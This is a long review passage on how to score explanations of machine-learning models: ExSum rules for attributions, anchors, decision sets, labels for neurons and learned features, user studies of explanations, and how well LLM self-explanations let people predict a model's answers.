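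The combined validity was 90.7 per cent on the sentences used to write the rules, so it hardly fell on new ones. But with a sharpness of 26.2 per cent, a random attribution would fall in the predicted range about 74 per cent of the time. The rules reduce the share of wrong predictions from about 26 per cent to 11 per cent. This is a real gain, but Zhou and colleagues call the resulting understanding crude.

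Only the first four rules predict whether a word's attribution will be positive or negative, and they cover about 11 per cent of the words. For the rest, apart perhaps from some individual stop words, the predicted range includes both positive and negative values. A weakly positive word can have an attribution as low as −0.11 without breaking its rule, so the network often counts such words against a positive label. Zhou and colleagues could not work out when this happens.

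The rules also fail to predict some large effects. The nearly neutral word "same" has an attribution of −0.82, but the ranges for neutral and weakly positive words go no lower than −0.15 and −0.11.

Only 64 per cent of stop words had attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, though most people would expect a sentiment classifier to ignore them. Some had larger attributions than strongly positive words, and stop words' ranges lean towards the positive side. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues point to SHAP's use of masking. A sentence without its stop words is ungrammatical, and the network tends to rate ungrammatical sentences as more negative, so the presence of a stop word appears to make the prediction more positive. One could test this by giving the network reviews with other kinds of grammatical mistakes. Even if the explanation is right, the bias may have little effect on well-written reviews,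 which already contain their stop words.

Negative adjectives were more predictable than positive words. In Zewe's article, Zhou suggests this may be because reviewers try to be polite when they criticise a film. If so, a harsh adjective might be an especially reliable sign of a bad review, but the study didn't test this.

Part of the contrast between positive and negative words comes from how sharpness works. The ranges for strongly positive words and for strongly negative words other than adjectives are mirror images, yet their sharpness is 40.0 and 71.4 per cent, because about 60 per cent of all attributions are at least 0.01 and only 29 per cent are −0.01 or lower. Predicting a negative attribution therefore excludes more possibilities, even though both rules require a size of only 0.01. Zhou and colleagues infer from the sharper rules that the network treats negative words as stronger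 evidence than positive ones. The adjectives support this better than the other words, because about nine in ten strongly negative adjectives have an attribution of −0.06 or lower, and Zhou and colleagues could not narrow the range for positive adjectives in a similar way.

The rule about names began as the researchers' own hasty generalisation. Zhou recounts in his thesis that they first noticed several names of actors and directors with positive attributions and wrote a rule that names have positive attributions. When they tuned it on all 300 sentences, they found that names are better described as having small attributions of either sign.

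Negations showed a clearer pattern. Words such as "not" and "nothing" almost always had negative attributions, regardless of the sentence's label or the word they modified. A reader who had seen only an explanation of "not bad" in which "not" had a positive attribution would have the wrong idea about this network. The rule for negations falls just short of the 90 per cent validity target. Reaching it would require raising the top of the range from 0.002 to 0.1, which would reduce sharpness from 65 to 11 per cent.

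### Eleven rules for pairs of questions

The second network has to recognise, for example, that "Is there a reason why we should travel alone?" means much the same as "What are some reasons to travel alone?" Zhou and colleagues found that the attributions depended heavily on the network's answer, so they wrote separate rules for pairs it labelled "different" and "same". All eleven rules have a validity of at least 90 per cent, but their sharpness varies widely.

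| Words | Sharpness when the label is "different" | Sharpness when the label is "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Non-matching words | 35.5% | no useful rule found |
| Question marks | 36.5% | 23.1% |
| Stop words | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Negations | 36.0% | 7.2% |
| All other words | 23.5% | 5.7% |

The average sharpness, weighted by coverage, is about 35 per cent for "different" and 21 per cent for "same". On the scoring pairs, the whole set has 100 per cent coverage, 90.0 per cent validity and 29.1 per cent sharpness.

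A matching word is a noun, verb, adjective or pronoun that occurs exactly once in the other question. Reaching 90 per cent validity requires a margin of 0.07 on either side of the match's attribution when the network predicts "different" and 0.18 when it predicts "same".

The two rules are almost equally sharp even though one range is more than twice as wide as the other, so the wider range must lie where attributions are rarer. This fits Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that matching words contribute more, and less predictably, when the network predicts "same".

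For non-matching words in pairs labelled "different", the range is [−0.35, 0.01], so they mostly push the network towards "different", as one would expect. For pairs labelled "same", no range with 90 per cent validity reached even 10 per cent sharpness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "different" is the network's default answer. In many "different" pairs the two questions are unrelated, so removing a word changes little and LIME returns stable weights. To answer "same", the network needs all parts of both questions to fit together, and how much each word matters depends on the exact wording. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

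They did compare their rules with a simple automatic method. For each word in the 500 pairs used for writing the rules, a program predicted a range around the word's average attribution, at almost the same sharpness as the handwritten rules. On new pairs the results were as follows:

| | Number of rules | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 11 | 100% | 90.0% | 29.1% |
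| Word averages | more than 2,000 | 82.3% | 84.4% | 29.4% |

The handwritten rules have better coverage and validity. But the comparison limits the program to the 500 pairs that people could reasonably work with, when it could have processed thousands. More data would have increased its coverage and probably its validity, though word averages can't capture whether a word has a match in the other question.

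The film reviews raise a similar problem, because the word-by-word reader had a trade-off between validity and sharpness comparable to that of the nine rules. Zhou and colleagues prefer the nine rules mainly because people can understand them, whereas nobody could learn much from 500 unrelated ranges. This is a good reason, but coverage, validity and sharpness don't measure how easily people can understand a set of rules, so a set could score well on all three and still be far too long to read.

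The handwritten rules for the film reviews also had an advantage, because they could draw on 300 sentences and automatic tuning, while the other simulated readers got at most 30 sentences. The rules' better scores for stop words and strongly positive words may come from the extra data as much as from the framework.

### Why the scores are low

Low sharpness could mean that the network is hard to describe. Zhou illustrates this in his thesis with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, so that people can check whether anyone has altered the file. For a one-megabyte file and a 128-bit hash, one could correctly compute how each input bit affects each output bit, which would give about a billion numbers. Nobody could use them to predict the hash of another file. At the other extreme is the linear model

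$$y = 10x_1 + 5x_2 + 3,$$

for which many methods return 10 and 5 at every input, and one explanation is enough to understand the whole model. Zhou places the two text classifiers far from the linear model, but nowhere near the hash function.

The scores alone can't show where a network lies on this scale, because they also depend on who writes the rules. A summary with 26 per cent sharpness shows that people can know at least this much about the attributions, but someone else might find a pattern that the first rule writers missed.

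Five of the nine rules for the film reviews depend directly on whether the dataset scores a word as positive or negative, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the summary suffers if important information is missing. They also suspect that attributions to single words are part of the problem, since one number per word can't describe how words interact. In his thesis, Zhou gives the example of a network that answers "positive" if either of two features is present. Separate scores for the two features would hardly reveal this, but grouping altered inputs by which of the features they change could.

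The attributions may also be wrong about the network. Zhou's thesis reports tests of attribution methods on datasets where the researchers knew which feature a successful network had to use. They weakened the link between inputs and labels, in the extreme case by making the labels random, and then added a feature that matched the new labels, such as a watermark on an image. A network with high accuracy on this data had to be using the added feature, so a faithful explanation should have highlighted it. No method did so consistently, and many did poorly when a network relied on the absence of a watermark.

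These tests did not cover SHAP and LIME on the two classifiers above, so they don't show that the ExSum results are wrong. But validity measures only whether a rule matches the attributions. If SHAP gave no weight to a cue that the film-review network uses, a rule that the cue has no effect could have perfect validity.

Even if the attributions are right, the rules do not predict what the network will answer. For the question pairs, readers must know the answer before they can tell which rules apply. Zhou and colleagues point out that rules about attributions can express a wider range of patterns and help to check whether a network is right for the right reasons. This is a fair defence if the goal is to study how a network arrives at its answers rather than to predict them.

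Zhou and colleagues also tried rules about how the film-review network's output changes when a sentence is edited, which avoids this problem. But they found that Polyjuice, the program meant to negate sentences, sometimes failed to do so, and they questioned how reliable explanations of this kind are.

### No test with readers

Understandability is about people, but the two case studies had no participants. The measures score a written rule whether or not anyone can understand, remember or apply it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that poor understanding of explanations may be a major reason explanations often fail to improve people's performance in experiments. The low scores make this plausible, but only a study with readers could show that they misunderstood the explanations in the ways that were simulated.

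Zhou accepts in his thesis that realistic user studies should be the definitive standard for explanation methods, but says they are expensive and that it is unclear whether results from one task, such as spotting fake reviews, transfer to another. For ExSum, a useful study could be fairly small. Researchers could give one group a few explained sentences and another group the same sentences plus the nine rules, then ask both to predict attributions and outputs for new sentences.

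They would also need to find out how well other people can write rules. Each rule set took three hours, and the researchers who wrote them had designed the framework and built its software. Zhou and colleagues defend the effort as necessary, because generalising from a few explanations is unreliable. Three hours is not long for an audit of a model that decides on thousands of loans, but it is a lot for a developer who retrains a model every day and may have to revise the rules each time.

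### Connections to other properties of explanations

Researchers often want explanations to match human expectations, to be similar for similar inputs, or to use natural examples. Zhou and colleagues argue that these qualities are related to understandability, though none guarantees that an explanation is correct.

They call the first quality human alignment. For images, researchers commonly test it by checking whether an explanation highlights the object the network recognised. Readers can also come to understand an unexpected explanation by changing their expectations, for instance by learning that punctuation matters to a network. The belief-guided reader didn't change its expectations, and its rules had low validity because the SHAP values didn't match its beliefs.

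Robustness means that similar inputs have similar explanations. This should make sharp rules easier to write, since an attribution that changes little between similar sentences will fit in a narrow range.

Researchers usually want the changed input in a counterfactual explanation to be close to the original and plausible, meaning that it reads like something a person might write. Both properties make it easier to see what has changed. Zhou and colleagues point out that an implausible counterfactual can sometimes be just as understandable. For instance, one could show that a network responds only to the word "great" by scrambling every other word in the review, which leaves the label unchanged, and then removing "great", which changes it.

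These connections are reasonable but untested. To test the connection with robustness, one could explain the same network with two methods, one more robust than the other, tune rules for both to 90 per cent validity, and compare the rules' sharpness. Comparing the two case studies wouldn't test this because they differ in task and network as well as explanation method.

### Later uses

Few researchers seem to have used ExSum, though a brief search could easily have missed some who did. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) and *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for testing explanations with people, both cite the original paper, but a citation does not show that anyone wrote or scored new rules. The software limits what others can do with it, since the *ExSum Package Documentation* describes a tool for text classifiers with two labels.

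Generating the rules automatically would remove much of the effort, but I found no published system that does this for ExSum. *EvalxNLP* (2025) describes a toolkit for comparing attribution methods on text classifiers, and a planned version would generate "if–then" rules from attributions.

*ExplainReduce* (2025) automates a related task. It starts with many local explanations, each a simple model that imitates the black box near one input, and uses a greedy algorithm to select a small set that together approximates the whole black box. Its coverage measure counts an input only if at least one selected model explains it with an error below a chosen limit, whereas an ExSum rule can cover a word and be wrong about it. People don't have to write anything, but they still have to understand the selected models and work out which one to use for a new input.

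## How else can a summary of a whole model be scored?

ExSum rules mostly predict a model's attributions. Some researchers instead score a summary by how well it predicts the model's outputs. Others try to predict activations, the numbers a network's units produce when processing an input.

### Rules that predict the output

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) named three properties that matter when people predict a model's behaviour. Coverage is how often people think they can predict it, precision is how often those predictions are right, and effort is how much work predicting takes. For anchors, they later defined versions of coverage and precision that a program can calculate without people.

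An anchor's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the original label, and it has to reach 95 per cent. Its coverage is the probability that the rule applies to an altered input at all:

$$\text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}[A(z)]$$

Here $A(z)$ is 1 if the input $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds conditions until the precision is high enough. Extra conditions can only lower the coverage, so the search keeps the rule with the highest coverage among the precise rules it finds.

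For a model of online loans, one anchor is that a credit score of 649 or less means "bad loan". Predictions near a decision boundary need much longer rules. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model estimated a 57 per cent chance that a man earned more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, occupation and race. Such a rule is correct but applies to few other people.

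Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who applied each anchor to new data wherever its conditions held. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, these users were right 93 to 99.7 per cent of the time, but the average anchor covered only 1 to 29 per cent of the inputs. Simulated users who applied a LIME explanation to every input were right 66 to 81 per cent of the time.

A single anchor is therefore a poor summary of a model, but several together can cover more of the data. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, the average anchor covered 4.8 per cent of the data, while ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half. A careful reader would have to answer "I don't know" for the other half.

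Precision and coverage correspond closely to ExSum's validity and coverage, but anchors have no counterpart to sharpness. Suppose a bank's model approves 96 per cent of applicants. A rule with no conditions that always predicts "approve" would then count as an anchor with perfect coverage, although it doesn't identify who gets refused. This was unlikely to happen in the experiments because Ribeiro and colleagues balanced their datasets. With unbalanced data, one should compare an anchor's precision with how common its label is.

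### Decision sets and merged rules

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared this format with decision lists, which connect their rules with "else if". One of the paper's decision lists contains the rule that patients over a certain body mass index and at least 60 years old have diabetes. This rule applies only to patients who meet neither of the two rules above it, so someone who reads it alone will apply it to the wrong people.

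In their user study, people answered multiple-choice questions about decision sets 17 per cent more accurately and 22 per cent faster than questions about decision lists. When they described a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate with decision sets. Most people described both formats as separate sets of conditions, which is correct only for decision sets. The decision sets in the paper also tended to have fewer and shorter rules, so some of their advantage may come from being smaller.

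These results raise a problem for ExSum. A union by precedence works like a decision list, because a later rule applies only where the earlier ones don't. Readers may well misread it in the same way, even if the union scores well as a whole.

The decision sets of 2016 were themselves the models, so they had no black box to describe. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, adapted them to summarise one. An outer condition selects a group, such as patients who smoke, and inner rules describe how the model decides within that group. A doctor who cares about exercise and smoking can ask for groups based on those two features. The program then looks for a summary that does well on several scores at once:

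- Disagreement: how often the rules give a different label from the black box.
- Rule overlap: how often more than one rule applies to the same input.
- Cover: how many inputs satisfy at least one rule.
- Size: the number of rules, along with the number of conditions in them.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses the term "fidelity" for low disagreement. The calculation is the same as for accuracy, except that the black box's outputs replace the true answers.

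For example, a summary of a loan model might be scored on 100 applicants. One rule predicts a refusal for anyone with at least two missed payments, and it applies to 30 applicants. Another predicts a refusal for anyone with less than two years in their job, and it applies to 25. Ten applicants satisfy both rules, so the cover is 45. The ten count as overlap even though both rules predict a refusal, because the reader gets two different reasons for it.

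Suppose the model approves five of these 45 applicants, none of whom satisfies both rules. The disagreement is then five. The other 55 applicants get a default label, which is the model's most common decision for them. If it approves 40 and refuses 15, the default is "approve" and is wrong 15 times. The summary makes 20 mistakes in total, but the formula for disagreement includes only the five that fall under a rule. The text of the 2019 paper describes disagreement as though it included all 20, while its predecessor, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), explicitly adds up the mistakes rule by rule.

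Even the complete figure needs to be compared with the score from always guessing the model's most common decision. The summary matches the model on 80 of the 100 applicants, but the model refuses 55, so always guessing "refuse" would match it on 55. If the model refused 80, always guessing "refuse" would do as well as the summary.

One can also build global rules from local ones. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with a rule for each explained prediction and repeatedly merges the most similar ones, as long as the result balances fidelity and size well. Suppose that under one rule the bank refuses people with at least three missed payments who want to borrow more than four times their monthly income, and under another it refuses people with at least two missed payments who want to borrow more than five times their monthly income. A merged rule could cover everyone with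 at least two missed payments who wants to borrow more than four times their monthly income.

This rule also covers an applicant with two missed payments who wants to borrow 4.5 times her income, although neither of the original rules did. People generalise from a few explanations in the same way, but only the program checks each generalisation against the model's outputs.

### Choosing or averaging attributions

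Submodular pick, the LIME paper's procedure for choosing examples, doesn't write any rules. It selects a few explained predictions that together show as many important features as possible. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of feature $j$'s weight in explanation $i$, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature and the score of a selection $V$ are

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}\qquad\qquad c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\{W_{ij}>0 \text{ for some } i\in V\}\;I_j$$

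Each feature's importance counts once toward the score, however many of the chosen explanations include it. If the first explanation uses missed payments and income, a second that uses missed payments and loan size adds only the importance of loan size. The program keeps adding whichever explanation raises the score most, until it has as many as a person is willing to read. This procedure always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible score.

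A high score means the reader has seen the important features, but they may still not know what those features do. In the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is present, every SHAP explanation gives both features a non-zero value, so any one of these explanations gets the maximum score under submodular pick. Yet, as we saw earlier, a reader can't tell from one explanation that the features interact.

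Another common summary is a bar chart of average SHAP values. Averaging the signed values tells the reader very little. If the features are independent and the baseline is the average output, the signed average over all inputs is zero for every feature of every model, because the increases and decreases cancel out. People therefore usually average the sizes of the values instead. This shows how much a feature matters, but not in which direction. The two models from earlier make the problem clear:

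| | Exactly one feature present | $0.5+0.5x_1-0.5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value of feature 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of its SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of adding feature 1 | +1 or −1, depending on feature 2 | always +0.5 |

Feature 2 also has the same averages in both models, so the bar charts would be identical. Box plots like those in Chromik's loan interface would show the difference, because the additive model is the only one where feature 1's SHAP value is always positive when the feature is present.

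### How much of the truth users are told

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes explanations by their soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if its claims about the system are true, and complete if it describes all of the system. A music recommender might come with the explanation that it suggests songs by artists the user has played often. If the recommender also uses the playing habits of similar listeners, this explanation is sound but far from complete.

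Soundness and completeness resemble validity and coverage, but they describe the information users receive, whatever form it takes. In a small study with a music recommender, completeness did more than soundness to help people form an accurate picture of the system. People also found very unsound explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

This is a reason not to pursue validity alone. People may learn less from a rule with 99 per cent validity that covers 2 per cent of cases than from a less valid rule that covers most of them. But a recommender's mistakes do little harm, and the best balance between validity and coverage could be different for a model that diagnoses patients.

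### Labels for neurons and learned features

Researchers also summarise individual parts of a network. They often collect the passages that most strongly activate a single neuron, then give the neuron a short label such as "days of the week". The label is a general claim about the neuron, and it can be wrong in the same way as a claim about a whole model.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For a given neuron, they collected the sentences from each of several datasets that activated it most strongly. The top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but those from another had a different pattern or none. This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of English sentences. For example, a neuron's top sentences in a collection of sports reports will all be about sport, whatever the neuron responds to.

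In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to score labels for neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. GPT-4 then used only this label to predict the neuron's activation at each word or word fragment of further passages. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0. The researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Most labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 (about 0.3 per cent) scored 0.8 or more.

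A low score may mean that the label is bad, that GPT-4 applied it badly, or that no short label fits the neuron. A high score isn't conclusive either, because many of the test passages activated the neuron strongly. Those passages show little about its weaker activations, when the neuron may be responding to something else.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated a label as the claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the label and on nothing else. This claim can be wrong in two ways. If the label is "days of the week" and the neuron activates on only 60 of 100 sentences that mention a day of the week, the label gives 40 false positives. If only 30 of 100 sentences that activate the neuron mention a day of the week, the label also misses 70. Both errors can occur even when the ten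 sentences that activate the neuron most strongly are all about Mondays.

Huang and colleagues applied this test to labels from the OpenAI project and found high error rates even among the labels with the best scores. They also changed the neurons' activations to test whether this altered how the network processed the concept in the label, and found little or no effect. A label can therefore describe when a neuron activates without describing how the neuron affects the network's output.

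More recent work mostly labels learned features instead of neurons. A learned feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, is trained to pick out. Predicting every activation for millions of features takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a simpler test called detection. A language model reads the label and several passages, then predicts whether the feature is active in each passage.

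*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separately checks whether text that fits a feature's label activates the feature, whether other text also activates it, and whether strengthening the feature makes the concept appear in the model's output. This is sensible because a single score would mix up failures that call for different remedies. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, for example, rewriting its label won't make the label both short and accurate.

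### Does showing people a summary help them decide?

Even a summary with excellent scores could be useless to its readers. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests, with a bonus for each correct decision. One group had no help from AI, and another saw a model's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation, such as SHAP values or an anchor.

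Users saw the anchor's precision and coverage, which researchers rarely show them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups at the strict threshold that Cau and Spano had set in advance. Twelve people called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that the rules were hard to understand or lacked reasoning.

*The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports their other experiment, which concerned job candidates. People could ask for one of four types of explanation, some of which included information about the whole model or its training data. The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or to over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong).

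Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, then combined data from both experiments to compare local explanations with what they call model-centric summaries. When the model was right, people who saw local explanations made more correct decisions than people who saw summaries. Converting the published coefficients into percentages gives an accuracy of about 59 per cent with local explanations and 49 per cent with summaries when the model had low confidence, and about 81 and 73 per cent when it had high confidence.

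This is weak evidence against summaries. Only the job experiment included a summary of the whole model. In the loan experiment, the "model-centric" explanation was the anchor for a single application. The analysis also covers only cases where the model was right, so anything that persuades people to agree with the model will raise their accuracy. Without a group that saw no explanation, the comparison can't show whether either type helped.

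Over-reliance would be a better test. Cau and Spano analysed 133 decisions where the model was wrong and had low confidence. They report that local explanations reduced over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thinking, but increased it among people who do. The p-value for this difference was 0.041, and the loan experiment included only one request where the model was wrong with low confidence, which every participant saw. The percentages are also inconsistent, since the text reports a fall from 28 to 11 per cent for the first group, but the coefficients imply a fall from about 81 to 62 per cent for the job task.

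These experiments give no good reason to think a summary helps people decide individual cases, but they barely tested summaries. They also measured whether people made the right decision about an applicant, and even someone who understands a model perfectly may not know whether a borrower will repay. A fairer test would give people a real summary and ask them to decide something about the model as a whole, such as which applicants a bank should not use it for.

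### The measures beside ExSum

Most of these measures have something like coverage and validity, but few have a counterpart to sharpness.

| Measure | Closest to coverage | Closest to validity | Closest to sharpness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores | Share of inputs that meet the conditions | Precision | None | How common the predicted label is |
| Fidelity and size of rule sets | Inputs under at least one rule | Agreement with the black box | None | How well a constant guess would do |
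| Submodular pick | Important features shown | None | None | What the features do |
| Average size of SHAP values | All inputs in the average | None | None | Direction, spread and interactions |
| Soundness and completeness | Completeness | Soundness | None | How precise the information is |
| Correlation with activations | Range of test passages | Correlation | Partial: a constant prediction earns nothing | Weak activations and effects on the output |
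| False positives and misses | Few misses | Few false positives | Partial: a label that is too broad gives false positives | Strength of activation |

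## Can people predict a model's outputs after reading its explanations?

Someone who understands how a model behaves should be able to predict what it will do with an input they haven't seen. Hase and Bansal built a test of this for *Evaluating Explainable AI*, with four phases:

1. Participants study 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the first 16.
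3. They study the same 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs on the same new inputs again.

The result that matters is the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without explanations}$$

People can learn a lot about a model from its inputs and outputs alone, so accuracy in phase 4 doesn't show how much the explanations helped unless researchers subtract the baseline. Chromik and colleagues' loan study, for example, had no baseline. Researchers can also compare two separate groups, only one of which sees explanations. This rules out practice as the cause of any difference, but it usually requires more participants because some people are better at the task than others.

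### Choices that decide what the test measures

An explanation of the test input can reveal the model's output to participants. LIME explanations, for example, often include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for the explanations and the test. In Hase and Bansal's own forward simulation test, participants see explanations only in the learning phase. In their counterfactual test, participants see an explanation of the original input while predicting the model's output for an edited version.

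People can also score well by solving the task themselves. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of film reviews correctly. A participant who judges reviews perfectly and always assumes the classifier agrees will predict 90 per cent of its outputs correctly without knowing anything about it. If the test reviews are chosen so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, the same participant scores 50 per cent. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their data between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. However, a score on balanced data doesn't measure how often people would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

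Studies also differ in whether participants may decline to answer. Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated anchors by human precision, which counts only the predictions participants choose to make. This favours explanations that apply to very few inputs. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, which makes methods easier to compare but doesn't reward participants for recognising what they don't know, unless the researchers also ask how confident they are.

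Finally, researchers have to choose the new inputs. If a new loan applicant differs from the explained one only by a month's time in her current job, the model will almost certainly give the same output, and participants can predict it without an explanation. If she differs in every respect, the explanation may not help. The most informative inputs are in between, and researchers have chosen them in very different ways.

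### The first test with all four controls

Hase and Bansal describe their experiment as the first to separate explained inputs from test inputs, measure accuracy without explanations, balance the data and require a prediction for every input. They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one task, the students predicted how a neural network would label sentences from film reviews. In the other, they predicted whether a network would estimate from census records that a person earned more than $50,000.

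The study compared LIME and anchors with three other kinds of explanation. A prototype explanation shows the stored example that the model considers most similar to the input, along with the most important features. A decision-boundary explanation edits the input step by step until the label changes. A composite explanation combines the other four.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
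|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Change with anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Change with prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Change with decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Change with composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The changes are in percentage points. The columns for film reviews and income records cover the same predictions as the columns for the two kinds of simulation, but group them by type of data. Only the changes in bold were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes. We would expect about one of the table's 20 comparisons to look significant by chance even if no method worked.

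The other results don't show that those methods fail. The margins of error are between 8 and 13 points, so the true effect of anchors on the income task could be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14. The prototype result is also hard to compare with the rest because the prototype method is itself a neural network, so participants who saw its explanations were predicting a different model from those who saw LIME.

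Practice may have contributed to the gains. Everyone studied the learning examples twice and answered the same questions twice, and no group did this without explanations. But accuracy fell in four of the 20 comparisons and barely changed in several others, so practice alone probably didn't help much.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve accuracy on either task. A developer who chose an explanation method by user ratings could easily pick one that does not help users predict the model's behaviour.

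### Language models that explain their own answers

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a table of attributions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether these explanations let people predict a model's answers to related questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability.

In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer "yes" for sparrows and penguins too. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so a question about bats is unsimulatable and doesn't count. Let $C^*$ be the set of related questions for which the explanation does imply an answer. For each such question $x'$, $h(x')$ is the answer that the reader infers and $o_{x'}$ is the one that the model gives. Simulation precision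 is the share of these questions for which the two agree:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb{1}\big[h(x')=o_{x'}\big]$$

If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins, the precision is 0.5. The model is right about penguins, but its explanation still misled the reader about how the model would answer.

Simulation generality measures how varied the questions in $C^*$ are:

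$$\text{generality}=1-\mathbb{E}_{x',x''\in C^*,\;x'\ne x''}\big[\alpha(x',x'')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions, which one can calculate from the words they share. An explanation that eagles can fly would apply only to questions about eagles, while the one about all birds applies to a much wider range. The two measures resemble ExSum's coverage and validity, though generality depends on how different the covered questions are, not how many there are.

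Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer and explain yes/no questions that require several facts, and questions about which of two replies to a post people would prefer. The two models also wrote the related questions. For the yes/no task, crowd workers who had passed an exam judged which answer, if any, each explanation implied. They could use general knowledge only where the explanation left something out. GPT-4 made these judgments for the preference task, where people often disagreed with one another.

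A language model can write its explanation before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a post-hoc explanation. The order made little difference to precision:

| | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

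In one failure, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

To check the method, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, so the measure can clearly distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Plausibility barely correlated with precision (0.01), although people agreed moderately well about which explanations were plausible (0.39). Training a model to give explanations people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

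Chen and colleagues consider a precision of about 80 per cent low for yes/no questions, but they didn't test how well people could predict the answers without the explanations. The models answered 76 per cent of the original questions correctly. If the models were about as accurate on the related questions, a reader who knew all the facts and ignored the explanations would have predicted almost as many answers correctly. On the preference task, the models were right only 67 per cent of the time, so knowing the correct answers would not have been enough to reach a precision of 89 per cent.

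### Predicting longer answers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of advice, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues ask only whether an explanation narrows down what the output will contain (*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, 2025). They split each explanation into pieces of information. A new input is simulatable if it contains all the relevant pieces, and precision is the share of the expected pieces that appear in the model's new output.

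For example, a model might explain that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotes. Given a new article about the opening of the Olympics that quotes an athlete, the reader should expect the summary to include both the opening and the quote. If it includes only the opening, the precision is 0.5.

Limpijankit and colleagues applied this to news summaries and to answers to people's medical questions. Student annotators checked which pieces appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's outputs:

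| | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical, chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical, post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, also gave higher precision for news (0.66 to 0.93) than for medical advice (0.46 to 0.66). Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models are better at explaining tasks that rely on a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, than those that rely on stored knowledge.

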